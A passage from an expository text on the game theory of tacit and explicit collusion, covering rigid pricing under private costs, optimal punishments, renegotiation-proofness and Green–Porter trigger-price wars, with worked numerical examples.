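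Athey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cheating. In an off-schedule deviation, a firm charges a price that no firm is supposed to charge, whatever its costs, so rivals recognize the cheating at once. In an on-schedule deviation, a firm charges the price meant for a firm with different costs, usually lower ones. Patience deters only off-schedule deviations. To prevent on-schedule deviations, the agreement itself must make the lower price unattractive to a high-cost firm.

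If an agreement must treat all firms alike after every history, any punishment falls on everyone. Under such an agreement, firms that insist on a price that always rises with cost can do no better than repeat the one-shot equilibrium. A firm with the highest possible cost never sells and earns nothing, and every other firm earns only what its cost advantage over less efficient firms allows. That advantage is the same at competitive prices as at any higher prices that give no firm a reason to charge the price meant for a firm with a different cost.

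Sufficiently patient firms do better with a rigid price. Each charges the most that buyers will pay, whatever its costs, and they split the market equally. Athey and colleagues prove that this is the best symmetric agreement if the distribution of costs is log-concave, as many common distributions are, or if buyers will pay far more than the highest cost. With a finite number of cost levels, the result needs an extra restriction, which holds when the levels are close enough together. The radio example fits this pattern because its quality gap is 2, far below the 20 at which separating the qualities would become worthwhile.

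Suppose two firms have costs that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers will pay up to 1. Each firm earns 1/6 per period in the one-shot equilibrium and 1/4 with a rigid price of 1. If the lower-cost firm always served the market at that price, each would earn 1/3 on average, so the rigid price is 75% efficient and competition is 50% efficient. The rigid price is less efficient here than in the radio market because the cost differences are large relative to the margin. If buyers would pay up to 2, its efficiency would be 90%.

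Private costs also raise the patience threshold. In this example it is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with 1/2 for two firms with equal and constant costs. A firm is most tempted to undercut when its cost is 0, because it then gains half the market at a margin of 1. But it expects its future costs to average 1/2, and collusion then earns it only 1/12 more per period than competition. If buyers would pay up to 2, the threshold would be 0.63.

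Nash reversion is the right threat for this calculation. Athey and colleagues show that if the distribution of costs is log-concave, no symmetric equilibrium punishes firms more harshly than a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium.

#### Permitted price cuts

Firms that are slightly too impatient to sustain a rigid price may still collude by letting a firm with very low costs charge less, which Athey and colleagues call an escape clause. The price cut has to be large, or firms with ordinary costs would use it too. With two firms, the cut removes about half the lowest-cost firm's margin, and with more firms it removes a larger share. The discount of 3.53 in the radio example works the same way. It lowers the threshold from 0.667 to 0.602 for sellers who see only penalties, but efficiency falls from 98% to 81%.

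An escape clause reduces both the temptation to cheat and the future profits at stake, so it helps only if firms rarely use it. Athey and colleagues prove that it works when very low costs are sufficiently unusual, but it fails when costs are uniformly distributed, as in the example with two firms. When it works, one firm may cut its price sharply while its rivals do nothing. An investigator might mistake this for unnoticed cheating or ordinary competition, although the agreement permits it.

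Following every low price with a brief price war would also discourage copying, but firms in the model gain nothing from doing so. For any agreement that uses such wars, Athey and colleagues construct one without them that has lower prices and gives each firm the same profit. Impatient firms should strictly prefer the agreement without wars, because high prices today make cheating more attractive and a war tomorrow leaves a cheater less to lose. The argument depends on buyers purchasing a fixed amount. When demand falls as the price rises, wars may sometimes help and the best price may be only partly rigid.

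The theory is one possible explanation for why several empirical studies have found that prices change less often in concentrated industries. Athey and colleagues also point to a European cartel of cartonboard producers that kept market shares stable and revised its price every six months. But stable prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since firms may have other reasons not to change them.

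Uncertainty about demand can have a similar effect. Hanazono and Yang (2007), in *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity*, study firms that each receive a private signal of current demand before setting a price. They find that when the signals are inaccurate, the best symmetric agreement has a rigid price.

### Rewarding honesty with future sales

Agreements that treat firms differently according to their past behaviour can recover the profit lost under a rigid price. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, Athey and Bagwell (2001) model an agreement in which a firm that reports high costs gives up sales now in return for a larger market share later. Firms then have less reason to pretend that their costs are low, because doing so sacrifices future sales. If costs can take only finitely many values, firms with a discount factor above some threshold below 1 can earn the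 full collusive profit. Firms repay each other in periods when their costs are equal, so the repayment does not reduce total profit.

A rough calculation indicates what this would take in the radio market when sellers see only penalties. A low-quality seller expects 5.5 if it admits its quality and 8.5 if it poses as high-quality at almost the same penalty, so honesty costs it 3. Suppose that whenever the two sellers report different qualities, the high-quality one makes the sale and owes the other a favour. Honesty raises a low-quality seller's chance of being owed a favour by 0.3 and lowers its chance of owing one by 0.3, so the favour must be worth at least 5. The debtor can repay it in slots when both sellers have the same quality, by letting the creditor make every sale instead of half of them. That is worth 0.99 per slot on average, so each favour would take about five slots to repay,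 or more once the sellers discount the future. The debtor must also be patient enough not to undercut its creditor in the meantime.

Such an agreement requires the sellers to keep track of who owes what. In the main version of Athey and Bagwell's model, firms tell one another their costs and propose market shares before they set prices. Athey and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement suits a few well-organized conspirators who meet often, and that a rigid price is more plausible for informal or tacit collusion. Favours are impossible in some markets. In a procurement auction with more than two bidders, for example, the buyer may announce the winning bid without naming the winner, so nobody can tell whom to reward.

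Favours also work less well when costs persist. A firm with high costs today may still have high costs when the others repay it, and the repayment then wastes profit too. *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) lets each firm's cost depend on its cost in the previous period. Rigid prices can again be the best firms can do, although firms with only two possible cost levels can still earn the full collusive profit if they are patient enough. Channel quality could persist in the same way if slots last seconds and a licence holder's own traffic changes over hours.

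## Choosing how hard and how long to punish

Permanent reversion to the one-shot equilibrium is one of many threats that can sustain a collusive agreement. A few periods of reversion can be enough if firms are patient, but impatient firms may need a harsher punishment. Firms can choose the length and severity of the punishment separately from the level of collusion.

### How long reversion has to last

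Suppose that after a deviation the firms play the one-shot equilibrium for T periods and then resume the agreement. The deviator gains D − C once and loses C − N in each of the next T periods. It keeps to the agreement if

δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ (D − C)/(C − N).

As T grows, the left-hand side approaches δ/(1 − δ), which gives the patience threshold for permanent reversion. In the two-firm quantity game, a firm that deviates from full collusion gains 1/64 and then loses 1/72 in each period of reversion, so the left-hand side must be at least 9/8.

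Reversion must last long enough for the sum δ + δ² + …, with one term for each period of punishment, to reach 9/8. At a discount factor of 0.9, one period gives 0.9 and two give 1.71, so two are enough. At 0.6 it takes three periods, and at 0.55 it takes five.

| Periods of reversion | Lowest discount factor that sustains full collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 0.554 |
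| 5 | 0.541 |
| For ever | 0.529 |

Each term in the sum is below 1, so T must exceed (D − C)/(C − N) however patient the firms are. With *n* firms in the quantity game, that ratio is (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*), so ten firms need at least four periods of reversion. In the market for identical radio channels with two sellers and one buyer, the ratio is 1/*q*. If each seller has a spare channel half the time (*q* = 0.5) and the discount factor is 0.9, three slots of reversion suffice. If each seller has a spare channel only a tenth of the time (*q* = 0.1), reversion must last at least eleven slots at any discount factor.

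A temporary reversion is as credible as a permanent one because nothing the firms do during it changes when collusion resumes.

Firms that want to limit reversion to a single period can collude slightly less. At a discount factor of 0.9, one period of reversion sustains an output of 0.259 each instead of 0.25, which still gives the firms 99% of the collusive gain.

### What a long punishment costs

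If every firm sees every action and nobody errs, no punishment takes place, so a longer threatened punishment does not reduce the firms' profits on the agreed path.

The length of a punishment matters when a mistake triggers it, such as a clerk entering the wrong quantity. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent reversion costs each firm 0.125 in present value, equal to one period of collusive profit. Two periods of reversion cost 0.024, about a fifth as much, and deter deviations from full collusion just as well. When firms observe one another only through noisy data, such errors are routine, and they determine how long a punishment should last.

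The mildest punishment that deters deviation costs the deviator only what it gained, which is 1/64, or an eighth of a period's collusive profit. Two periods of reversion punish more than this because firms cannot revert for a fraction of a period. They could instead produce 0.343 each for one period, slightly above the one-shot output of 0.333, and then resume collusion. But firms need an extra incentive to produce anything other than the one-shot output, since each could earn more in that period by producing a different amount.

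### The worst credible threat

Let P be the deviator's average payoff starting in the period after it deviates. The patience threshold is (D − C)/(D − P), so a lower P lets less patient firms collude. Under permanent Nash reversion, P equals N.

The game that remains after a deviation is the same as the game at the start, so firms can threaten any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole repeated game, including one that starts with heavy losses. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proves that with discounting, among the subgame-perfect equilibria in which nobody randomizes, there is a worst one for each player. He calls the set of these worst equilibria an optimal penal code. It can support any path of play that some credible threat can support.

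The search for a plan is much simpler because a plan for *n* players needs only *n* + 1 paths: the agreed path and one punishment for each player. The same punishment follows every deviation by a given player, large or small, so there is no need, in Abreu's words, to "make the punishment fit the crime." A threat that deters the most profitable deviation also deters the rest.

A punishment may require the punished player to act against its immediate interest. If that player refuses, the others restart the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player punishments also restart, but they rely on very patient players, while Abreu's result holds at any discount factor.

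### Stick and carrot in the quantity game

Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) applies the theory to identical firms. It finds that in the harshest punishment that treats them all alike, every firm, including those that did not cheat, overproduces for one period, and then all return to collusion. The prospect of that return (the carrot) makes firms willing to go through the bad period (the stick).

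In the quantity game, let each firm produce *s* in the bad period. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Profit in the bad period.** Each firm earns *s*(1 − 2*s*). This falls short of the collusive profit of 1/8 by 2(*s* − 1/4)².
2. **Keeping to the agreement.** A deviator gains 1/64 now and goes through one bad period next, so δ × 2(*s* − 1/4)² must be at least 1/64. A larger *s* makes this easier.
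3. **Going through with the punishment.** A firm that plays its best reply to *s* instead gains (3*s* − 1)²/4 now, and the bad period is repeated. The gain must be no more than δ × 2(*s* − 1/4)². Above the one-shot output, a larger *s* makes this harder.
4. **Balancing the two.** The lowest discount factor that satisfies both conditions makes the two temptations equal, so (3*s* − 1)²/4 = 1/64 and *s* = 5/12.

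The price then drops to 1/6 for one period, compared with 1/2 under collusion and 1/3 in the one-shot equilibrium. Each firm earns 5/72 instead of 9/72, a loss of 1/18, so

δ* = (1/64)/(1/18) = 9/32 ≈ 0.28.

The threshold discount factor under Nash reversion is 9/17, or about 0.53. The general formulas in Lambertini and Sasaki (1998), *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation*, yield the same output and threshold when products are identical.

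At a discount factor of 9/32, a punished firm's discounted average profit is (23/32)(5/72) + (9/32)(1/8) = 49/576 per period, compared with 1/9, or 64/576, under Nash reversion. The punishment is harsher overall even though the firms return to full collusion after one period.

The same method finds the best partial agreement for firms with discount factors below 9/32. The two temptations are again equal when output in the bad period is as far above the one-shot output as the agreed output is below it. This distance is 8δ/27. At a discount factor of 0.2, the firms agree on 0.274 each and threaten 0.393, which earns them 92% of the collusive gain, compared with 60% under Nash reversion. At 0.1, they get 58% instead of 33%. At 0.5, just below 9/17, partial collusion backed by Nash reversion already earns 99.7%, so a harsher threat adds little.

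These numbers treat the price as a margin over a unit cost, so it can fall below zero. MIT OpenCourseWare uses a version in which the price stops at zero. If production is also free, each firm can produce 1, which brings the price to zero whatever the other does. Neither firm then earns anything or gains by cutting back alone, so this is a one-shot equilibrium. One period of it as punishment deters deviation at any discount factor of 1/8 or more. But the equilibrium is fragile, because a firm would lose nothing by producing less and would profit if its rival also produced less. A prediction of collusion that relies on this punishment therefore deserves little trust.

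### Punishing the firms unequally

The threshold of 9/32 is the lowest that a punishment treating both firms alike can achieve. Yasuda (2005) points out in *A note on Abreu (1986)* that such a punishment is the harshest possible only if it holds firms to their minimax payoff. That payoff is 0 here, well below the average of 49/576 per period that each firm gets during the punishment, so a punishment that treats the firms unequally could be harsher. The harshest unequal punishments are complicated and less well understood. Delbono and Lambertini (2016) argue in *On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game* that in small cartels the harshest punishment takes two periods instead of one.

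An unequal punishment can sustain collusion at discount factors below 9/32. Suppose the deviator produces 1/8 and its rival 1/2 for one period after a deviation, and then both return to 1/4. The price during the punishment is 3/8, so the deviator earns 3/64 and the rival 12/64, compared with 8/64 each under collusion.

- **Deviating from the agreement** gains 1/64 and costs 5/64 in the next period.
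- **Resisting the punishment** gains the deviator 1/64, because its best reply to 1/2 earns 4/64. The punishment then starts again, which costs 5/64.
- **Failing to punish** gains the rival 1/256, because its output is slightly above its best reply. It then becomes the punished firm, which again costs 5/64.

All three conditions hold if δ is at least 1/5. No credible threat could bring the threshold below 1/9, the value of (D − C)/(D − P) when P is 0.

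### When nothing harsher is available

Nash reversion is sometimes already the harshest punishment available. When price-setting firms sell identical products at the same cost, reversion leaves each with zero profit, and a firm can always secure that much by closing down. Lambertini and Sasaki confirm that the threshold discount factor for two firms stays at 1/2. Firms can still make the punishment shorter. In the linear market with prices measured relative to cost, one period at a price of −0.21 loses each firm 1/8, and at a discount factor of 1/2 the later collusive profits are worth exactly 1/8. This one-period punishment is therefore as severe as permanent reversion.

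If the products are imperfect substitutes, firms earn positive profits in the one-shot equilibrium, so harsher punishments help. Suppose an extra unit sold by a rival lowers a firm's price half as much as an extra unit of its own. For two price-setting firms, Lambertini and Sasaki's formula then gives a threshold discount factor of 0.28 with harsher punishments, compared with 0.53 under permanent Nash reversion.

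In the market for identical radio channels, Nash reversion is also the harshest threat. A seller can always secure its one-shot profit by charging the ceiling *v*, whatever its rivals charge, so no punishment can lower Kasbekar and Sarkar's threshold for an agreement to charge *v*. When quality varies, a punishment could be slightly harsher than reversion. In the running example, a seller can secure 2.64 per slot against any punishment and gets 2.82 after reversion. With a discount of 0.1 on good channels, the harshest punishment would lower the threshold from 0.702 to no lower than 0.683.

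#### Limits on losses

In other markets, harsher punishments exist in theory, but firms cannot carry them out. A firm's capacity limits how much it can produce, a regulator may forbid prices below some floor, and lenders may not tolerate losses. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, study how far lengthening a punishment can make up for its being milder.

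Suppose each firm in the quantity game can produce at most 3/8. This is enough for the best deviation from full collusion, so the temptation is unchanged, but firms can no longer use a stick of 5/12. One period at 3/8 lowers each firm's profit by only 1/32, and the threshold rises from 0.28 to 0.50. A second period at 3/8 brings it down to 0.366. If the punishment can last any number of periods, the formula of Billette de Villemeur and colleagues gives 4/11, or 0.364. Adding periods stops helping because the punished firm must prefer accepting the first period of punishment to restarting the sequence, and a longer punishment delays the return to collusion, which makes that return worth less to the firm.

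The 2009 version of their paper, *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, finds that in linear quantity competition the rule that prices cannot be negative never constrains two or three firms. With up to five firms, the price in the stick period exceeds unit cost by (3 − *n*)/(2(*n* + 1)) in the units used here. This is 1/6 for two firms and 0 for three, so the price cannot be negative. Five firms would have to sell at 1/6 below cost, which is impossible if unit cost is less than 1/6. If unit cost is at least 1/6, their threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.45.

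Firms with high unit or fixed costs lose more in a price war, so they can threaten each other with harsher punishment. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues offer this as an explanation for George Symeonidis's finding that collusion is more likely in capital-intensive industries, a pattern economists had attributed to barriers to entry. They also cite a study of Quebec's provincial price floor for petrol, under which price wars became milder but lasted longer, and average margins barely changed. Both findings fit the theory, but they may have other explanations.

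### Stage games with several moves

Abreu's result that one punishment per player is enough assumes that players move simultaneously within each period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that the result can fail when players move in turn. The other players can then respond to a deviation within the same period, and if responding lowers their own payoffs, they need a reward that depends on how much they lose.

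One example has three players. In each period, the first can cooperate, which gives the other two 20 to share, or offer them bribes that add up to 10. The first player gains from bribing if at least one of the others accepts, so deterring bribery requires both to refuse. Under a single punishment plan, refusal leads to cooperation with equal shares of 10 each, whatever the bribes were. A player offered the whole bribe of 10 then refuses only if 10δ ≥ 10(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. If whoever refused the larger bribe instead gets a larger future share, up to 20 per period, the threshold drops to 1/3.

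Another example concerns two partners who must each invest 1 to produce revenue of 4. After both have invested, the first offers the second a payment, which the second may refuse, in which case nobody gets any revenue. In a single round the first offers nothing, so neither invests. Suppose they meet repeatedly with a discount factor of 1/2. If any low offer leads both to stop investing for good, the second partner can count on a payment of at most 1.5. A plan that distinguishes between deviations raises this to 2:

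- **An offer between 1 and 2** is accepted, and the partners never invest again.
- **An offer below 1** is refused, which costs both partners their investment. They then invest again in the next period, and the payment returns to 2.

Slightly short payments end the relationship, while insultingly small ones cause a brief standoff, because the second partner will give up a payment in hand only if it is small. Analysts who model suppliers and buyers, or bidders in an open auction, should therefore check each kind of deviation separately. If players are patient enough, a single punishment works as well as different ones for different deviations. In the investment example, this happens once the discount factor reaches 0.6.

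### Would the firms really go through with it?

Even if no firm would abandon a punishment on its own, all of them may prefer to abandon it together. After a deviation in the quantity game, Nash reversion gives each firm 1/9 per period, while resuming collusion would give each 1/8. The stick-and-carrot punishment has the same weakness, since both firms earn only 5/72 in the bad period. If each firm expects the other to agree to resume collusion, it expects no punishment for deviating, so the threat does not deter it.

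Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, make this objection. They find it inconsistent to say that players can sustain cooperation but would give it up forever after one of them cheats once. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would want to exchange for another situation in the same plan.

A punishment passes this test if it rewards the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, suppose A has defected. A then cooperates for one period while B defects, and after that both cooperate again. B earns 5 in that period instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, so B has no reason to call off the punishment. This punishment sustains cooperation if δ is at least 2/3, whereas permanent reversion requires only 1/2. More refined punishments lower this threshold to 1/2. Farrell and Maskin report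 that van Damme, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1989), showed that punishments of this kind can sustain cooperation whenever any credible threat can. They add that this is unusual and stems from a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma, where one player can hold the other to the minimax payoff while earning more than under cooperation.

The unequal punishments in the quantity game have the same property. The table shows profits in the first period after a deviation. Under collusion, each firm earns 0.125.

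| Punishment | Deviator's profit | Rival's profit | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash reversion for ever | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| Both produce 5/12 for one period | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.28 |
| Deviator produces 1/8 and rival 1/2 for one period | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.20 |
| Deviator produces nothing and rival 1/2 for one period | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows the rival prefers the punishment to collusion. In the last row the rival also earns the whole monopoly profit of 1/4, so both firms would not prefer any other arrangement, even one outside the plan. That meets the stronger test that Farrell and Maskin propose. This punishment still requires slightly less patience than Nash reversion.

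Farrell and Maskin use such punishments to work out which divisions of the monopoly profit very patient firms can sustain. In quantity competition, each firm must receive more than 1/9 of that profit, or more than 1/4 if the punishments cannot waste any profit, so an equal split easily meets both conditions.

Punishments are much harder to design when firms compete on price with identical products. The deviator can undercut any price that earns the punisher a profit and earn almost as much itself, so a punishment with fixed prices cannot reward the punisher without giving the deviator the same opportunity. The punisher has to randomize its price, and each firm then needs about 32% of the monopoly profit. Even these plans fail the stronger test when firms are very patient.

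Some games do not allow punishments of this kind. In Farrell and Maskin's variant of stone, paper, scissors, where both players lose if they choose the same thing, only the one-shot equilibrium payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, patient players have an efficient plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the general conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The quantity-game punishments in the table do not depend on that proof, since each can be checked one deviation at a time.

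### The case for plain reversion

The objection assumes that firms can talk after a deviation and will believe each other. Farrell and Maskin describe several theories that drop this assumption. In Geir Asheim's, the original plan remains a norm that any player can insist on restoring. A firm that accepts an offer to forget the deviation could cheat at once and then demand a return to the norm, under which nobody would punish it. Its rival foresees this and makes no offer. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* adds to each period a stage in which one player may propose a new plan, and shows how players can punish someone for an improper proposal.

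Nash reversion is also simple for firms to carry out. Each firm maximizes its own profit, and nobody has to work out who deviated or what each firm should now produce. Punishments that reward the rival require the deviator to cut its output below its best reply and let the other firm take the market. Firms that never talk are unlikely to share an understanding detailed enough for this. Returning to collusion early also requires a new agreement, and talks about one may give a competition authority the evidence it needs.

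Farrell and Maskin's objection therefore applies more strongly to organized cartels than to firms that collude without speaking. A cartel that meets regularly can forgive a deviator, but it can also arrange for the deviator to sell less for a while. Firms that only watch each other's prices are more likely to fall back on competition. The theory is less settled for more than two firms, because some of them might strike a deal without the rest. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own definitions are right in that case.

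For two firms in the quantity game, the choice of punishment affects whether they can sustain full collusion only if the discount factor is between about 0.2 and 0.53. Above that range, a few periods of Nash reversion are enough. Within it, full collusion depends on the firms being able to coordinate on a harsher punishment, so an analyst should look for signs that they can, such as regular meetings or a record of short, deep price wars followed by quick recoveries.

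## Punishing when deviations cannot be seen clearly

When firms see everything their rivals do, they never have to carry out a well-chosen punishment unless one of them makes a mistake. Many firms see much less. A supplier that negotiates prices privately with business customers knows its own sales, but when no order arrives, it cannot tell whether the customer needed nothing or a rival offered a discount. Such firms can still collude, but they must go through price wars even when nobody has cheated. They must choose both what triggers a war and how long it lasts.

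### Two firms that see only their own sales

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, developed the theory for firms that choose quantities. Jean Tirole's textbook has a simpler version with two price-setting firms, which Ellison works through in an MIT lecture.

The firms sell an identical product at the same cost and agree to charge the monopoly price. In each period, there is a probability α that no buyers turn up. Otherwise the firms earn a total profit of π and split it equally. Neither sees the other's price or sales, so a firm that sells nothing does not know whether there were no buyers or its rival undercut it.

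If the firms kept charging the monopoly price after a period without sales, each could undercut the other at no risk. They therefore have to respond to every such period with a price war, charging cost for T periods before returning to the monopoly price.

Let V be the present value of a firm's profits at the start of a collusive period. At the start of a price war, the present value of its profits is δᵀV, because the firms earn nothing until the war ends.

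1. **Keeping to the agreement.** The firm earns π/2 and continues colluding with probability 1 − α, and faces a war with probability α. So V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδᵀ⁺¹V.
2. **Undercutting.** The firm earns π if there are buyers, but its rival sells nothing in either case, so a war is certain. This yields (1 − α)π + δᵀ⁺¹V.
3. **Comparing the two.** The firm complies if (1 − δᵀ⁺¹)V ≥ (1 − α)π. Solving the first equation for V and substituting it gives

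2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The left-hand side is 0.972 for a war of one period and 1.037 for a war of two, so the shortest war that deters cheating lasts two periods. The firms then earn, on average, 85% of what they would earn if they always charged the monopoly price and never had a war. Permanent reversion also deters cheating, but with it they earn only 53%, because on average they collude for ten periods before demand vanishes and ends the agreement.

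### Why patience does not remove the loss

More patience cannot raise efficiency above a fixed ceiling in this scheme. Let L be the present value of what a firm loses when a war starts. Undercutting gains the firm π/2 with probability 1 − α, and it raises the probability of a war from α to 1, which is also an increase of 1 − α. To deter undercutting, L must therefore be at least π/2. Honest firms lose L with probability α in every collusive period, so their average profit is at most (1 − α)π/2 − απ/2. Dividing this by the profit without wars, (1 − α)π/2, gives

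efficiency ≤ (1 − 2α)/(1 − α).

The ceiling on efficiency does not depend on the discount factor. At α = 0.1 it is 89%, and firms with a discount factor of 0.725 reach it with two-period wars. For more patient firms, two periods of war cost more than deterrence requires, and efficiency falls to 85% at δ = 0.9 and 84% at 0.99. They could get back to 89% by using a public random draw after each period without sales to decide whether to skip the war. At δ = 0.9 they could skip about 27% of wars. A harsher war would not help, because deterrence requires L to be only π/2.

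The table shows how the results change with α. The last three columns give efficiency. All columns except the second and the last assume a discount factor of 0.9.

| Chance of no demand (α) | Patience threshold with permanent reversion | Shortest workable war | Shortest war | Permanent reversion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 periods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 2 periods | 92% | 69% | 95% |
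| 0.1 | 0.56 | 2 periods | 85% | 53% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 periods | 75% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 4 periods | 52% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 8 periods | 33% | 22% | 33% |

The first row shows perfect observation, where the threat of punishment does not reduce profits. When α is small, noise barely raises the patience threshold but reduces profits a good deal. An analyst who checks only whether δ reaches the threshold will therefore overestimate what the cartel earns. When α is 1/2 or more, the firms cannot collude.

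Noise also limits how many firms can collude. With *n* firms, each earns π/*n* from colluding and gains (1 − 1/*n*)π by undercutting, so the same argument gives a ceiling of 1 − (*n* − 1)α/(1 − α), which falls to zero when *n* reaches 1/α. If demand vanishes in one period out of ten, ten or more firms cannot collude in this way, however patient they are. Ellison thinks poor observation is probably the most important reason collusion is harder in practice than the perfect-observation model implies.

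In this example the firms always know when a price war is due, because neither sells anything if demand vanishes, and a firm that has cheated knows that its rival sold nothing. The radio-channel sellers would be worse off if they saw only their own sales. A seller that made a sale would not know whether its rival had lost the random draw or had no channel to offer, so it could not tell whether the rival was about to start a price war.

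### Green and Porter's trigger price

Green and Porter avoid this difficulty by assuming that every firm sees the same market price. Firms choose quantities, and the price depends on their total output multiplied by a random demand factor that nobody observes. The firms produce restricted outputs until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs for T periods, whatever happens to the price, and resume colluding. If F is the probability that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies, each firm's average payoff is

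N + (1 − δ)(C − N) / [1 − δ + F(δ − δᵀ⁺¹)].

A firm that produces slightly more than its agreed output earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium, the marginal gain in current profit at the agreed output equals the marginal expected loss from a price war.

In equilibrium, no firm in this model cheats, and all the firms know this. When the price falls below the trigger, they can infer that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. The war is credible, like any reversion to the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms agreed to overlook the low price, nothing would deter overproduction in the next collusive period. Firms that can talk after a low price have a stronger reason to call off the war than firms punishing a real deviation, because no firm has cheated.

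The two-firm quantity game shows how to choose the trigger and the length of the price war together. Suppose the random factor is lognormal with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10%, and the discount factor is 0.9. For each length, the table gives the trigger and output that earn the firms the most.

| Length of war | Trigger, relative to the expected price | Chance of a war after each collusive period | Output per firm | Share of the collusive gain |
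|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | – | – | 0.333 | 0% |
| 2 periods | 6% below | 30% | 0.311 | 31% |
| 5 periods | 11% below | 14% | 0.286 | 54% |
| 10 periods | 14% below | 8% | 0.279 | 60% |
| For ever | 16% below | 5% | 0.276 | 64% |

The quantity-setting firms do best with the longest possible price war, whereas the price-setting firms did best with the shortest one that deterred cheating. The price-setting firms have only one piece of evidence, a period without sales, and cannot make it more reliable. The quantity-setting firms can, by lowering the price that triggers a war. The further the price falls, the stronger the evidence of overproduction rather than weak demand, so a severe war that starts only after a very low price does more to deter cheating for each false alarm. The severe threat also compensates for most small deviations going unpunished.

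Even with the best trigger, the firms agree on an output of 0.276 instead of the full collusive 0.25. Green and Porter report that Porter proved in another 1983 article, on optimal trigger prices, that firms should generally produce more than the full collusive output. Near the joint maximum, producing slightly more lowers their joint profit very little, but it reduces the temptation to cheat and therefore the need for price wars to deter it.

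With noise, a little patience may also no longer be enough to sustain any collusion. With perfect observation, firms with a discount factor of 0.5 get 99.7% of the collusive gain. With 10% noise, they get none of it from a trigger and Nash reversion. A small deviation raises the probability of a war only slightly, so as the firms scale back the agreement, the deterrent shrinks as fast as the temptation. In this example, the firms can sustain an output below 1/3 only if the discount factor is at least about 0.53.

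Green and Porter list four features that an industry needs for their model to fit:

- It is stable over time, so the firms know what to expect.
- Output is all that the firms can vary, so they cannot divide the market or punish one firm separately.
- Apart from each firm's own output, information is public, including a common signal such as the market price.
- That signal is an imperfect guide to what the firms did.

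In Green and Porter's model, collusion could not last without repeated price collapses. This matters for policy because economists had often interpreted such collapses as failed attempts to form a cartel, and some argued that the authorities need not intervene. Alternating high and low prices can also help an investigator detect collusion, because constant prices might come from either competition or a cartel that never needs to punish anyone.

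### Harsher wars

Nash reversion limits how far the quantity-setting firms can lower their trigger price. They could lower it further with a punishment worse than the one-shot equilibrium, such as the stick-and-carrot punishment. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, show that the best agreement treating all firms alike needs only two output levels and two sets of prices, one that moves the firms out of collusion and one that moves them back.

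In Ellison's account, the firms end the punishment and return to collusion when the market price falls low enough, rather than after a fixed number of periods. This gives each firm a reason to overproduce during the punishment, since that makes an early end more likely. A run of unexpectedly strong demand can prolong the punishment even when every firm is producing what it requires.

David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains the reason for using the harshest available punishment. A milder one would have to be triggered by a wider range of prices, which would be worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

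### Punishing one firm instead of all of them

Price wars waste profit because they punish everyone. If the firms' data indicate who cheated, they can instead move business from the suspect to its rivals. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that patient players can avoid most of the loss in this way. Ellison gives the example of two firms, one with more customers in the eastern United States and the other with more in the west. If prices fall more in the east, the eastern firm is more likely to have cheated, so for a time it charges slightly more than the monopoly price and its rival charges slightly less.

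Suppose that cheating raises a firm's chance of being the suspect from 10% to 60% and does not change its rival's chance. To deter cheating, the business that a suspect loses to its rival must then be worth at least twice the gain from cheating. An honest firm still falls under suspicion in 10% of periods, but it gains business in the 10% when its rival is the suspect, so on average it loses nothing. The firms in Athey and Bagwell's model, whose costs are private, exchange favours on the same principle.

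The method fails in Green and Porter's market, where the price depends only on total output, so firms cannot tell from it who deviated. The method also requires patient players. Hörner and Takahashi (2016) compare how quickly players approach the payoffs that unlimited patience would allow. With perfect observation, sufficiently patient players attain any such payoffs exactly, provided each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. With noisy public signals, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.975 roughly halves it.

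Targeted punishments matter most in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study groups in which each member's results include some independent noise. If the players are all rewarded and punished together, as in a price war, the patience they need to cooperate grows exponentially with the size of the group, because one member's behaviour hardly changes the chance that the group falls short. With individual sanctions, large groups can cooperate as long as information about each member is good enough relative to how patient the members are. They cite the federation that sells over 90% of Canada's maple syrup, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 producers and can fine offenders or seize their syrup.

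### Trading information against patience

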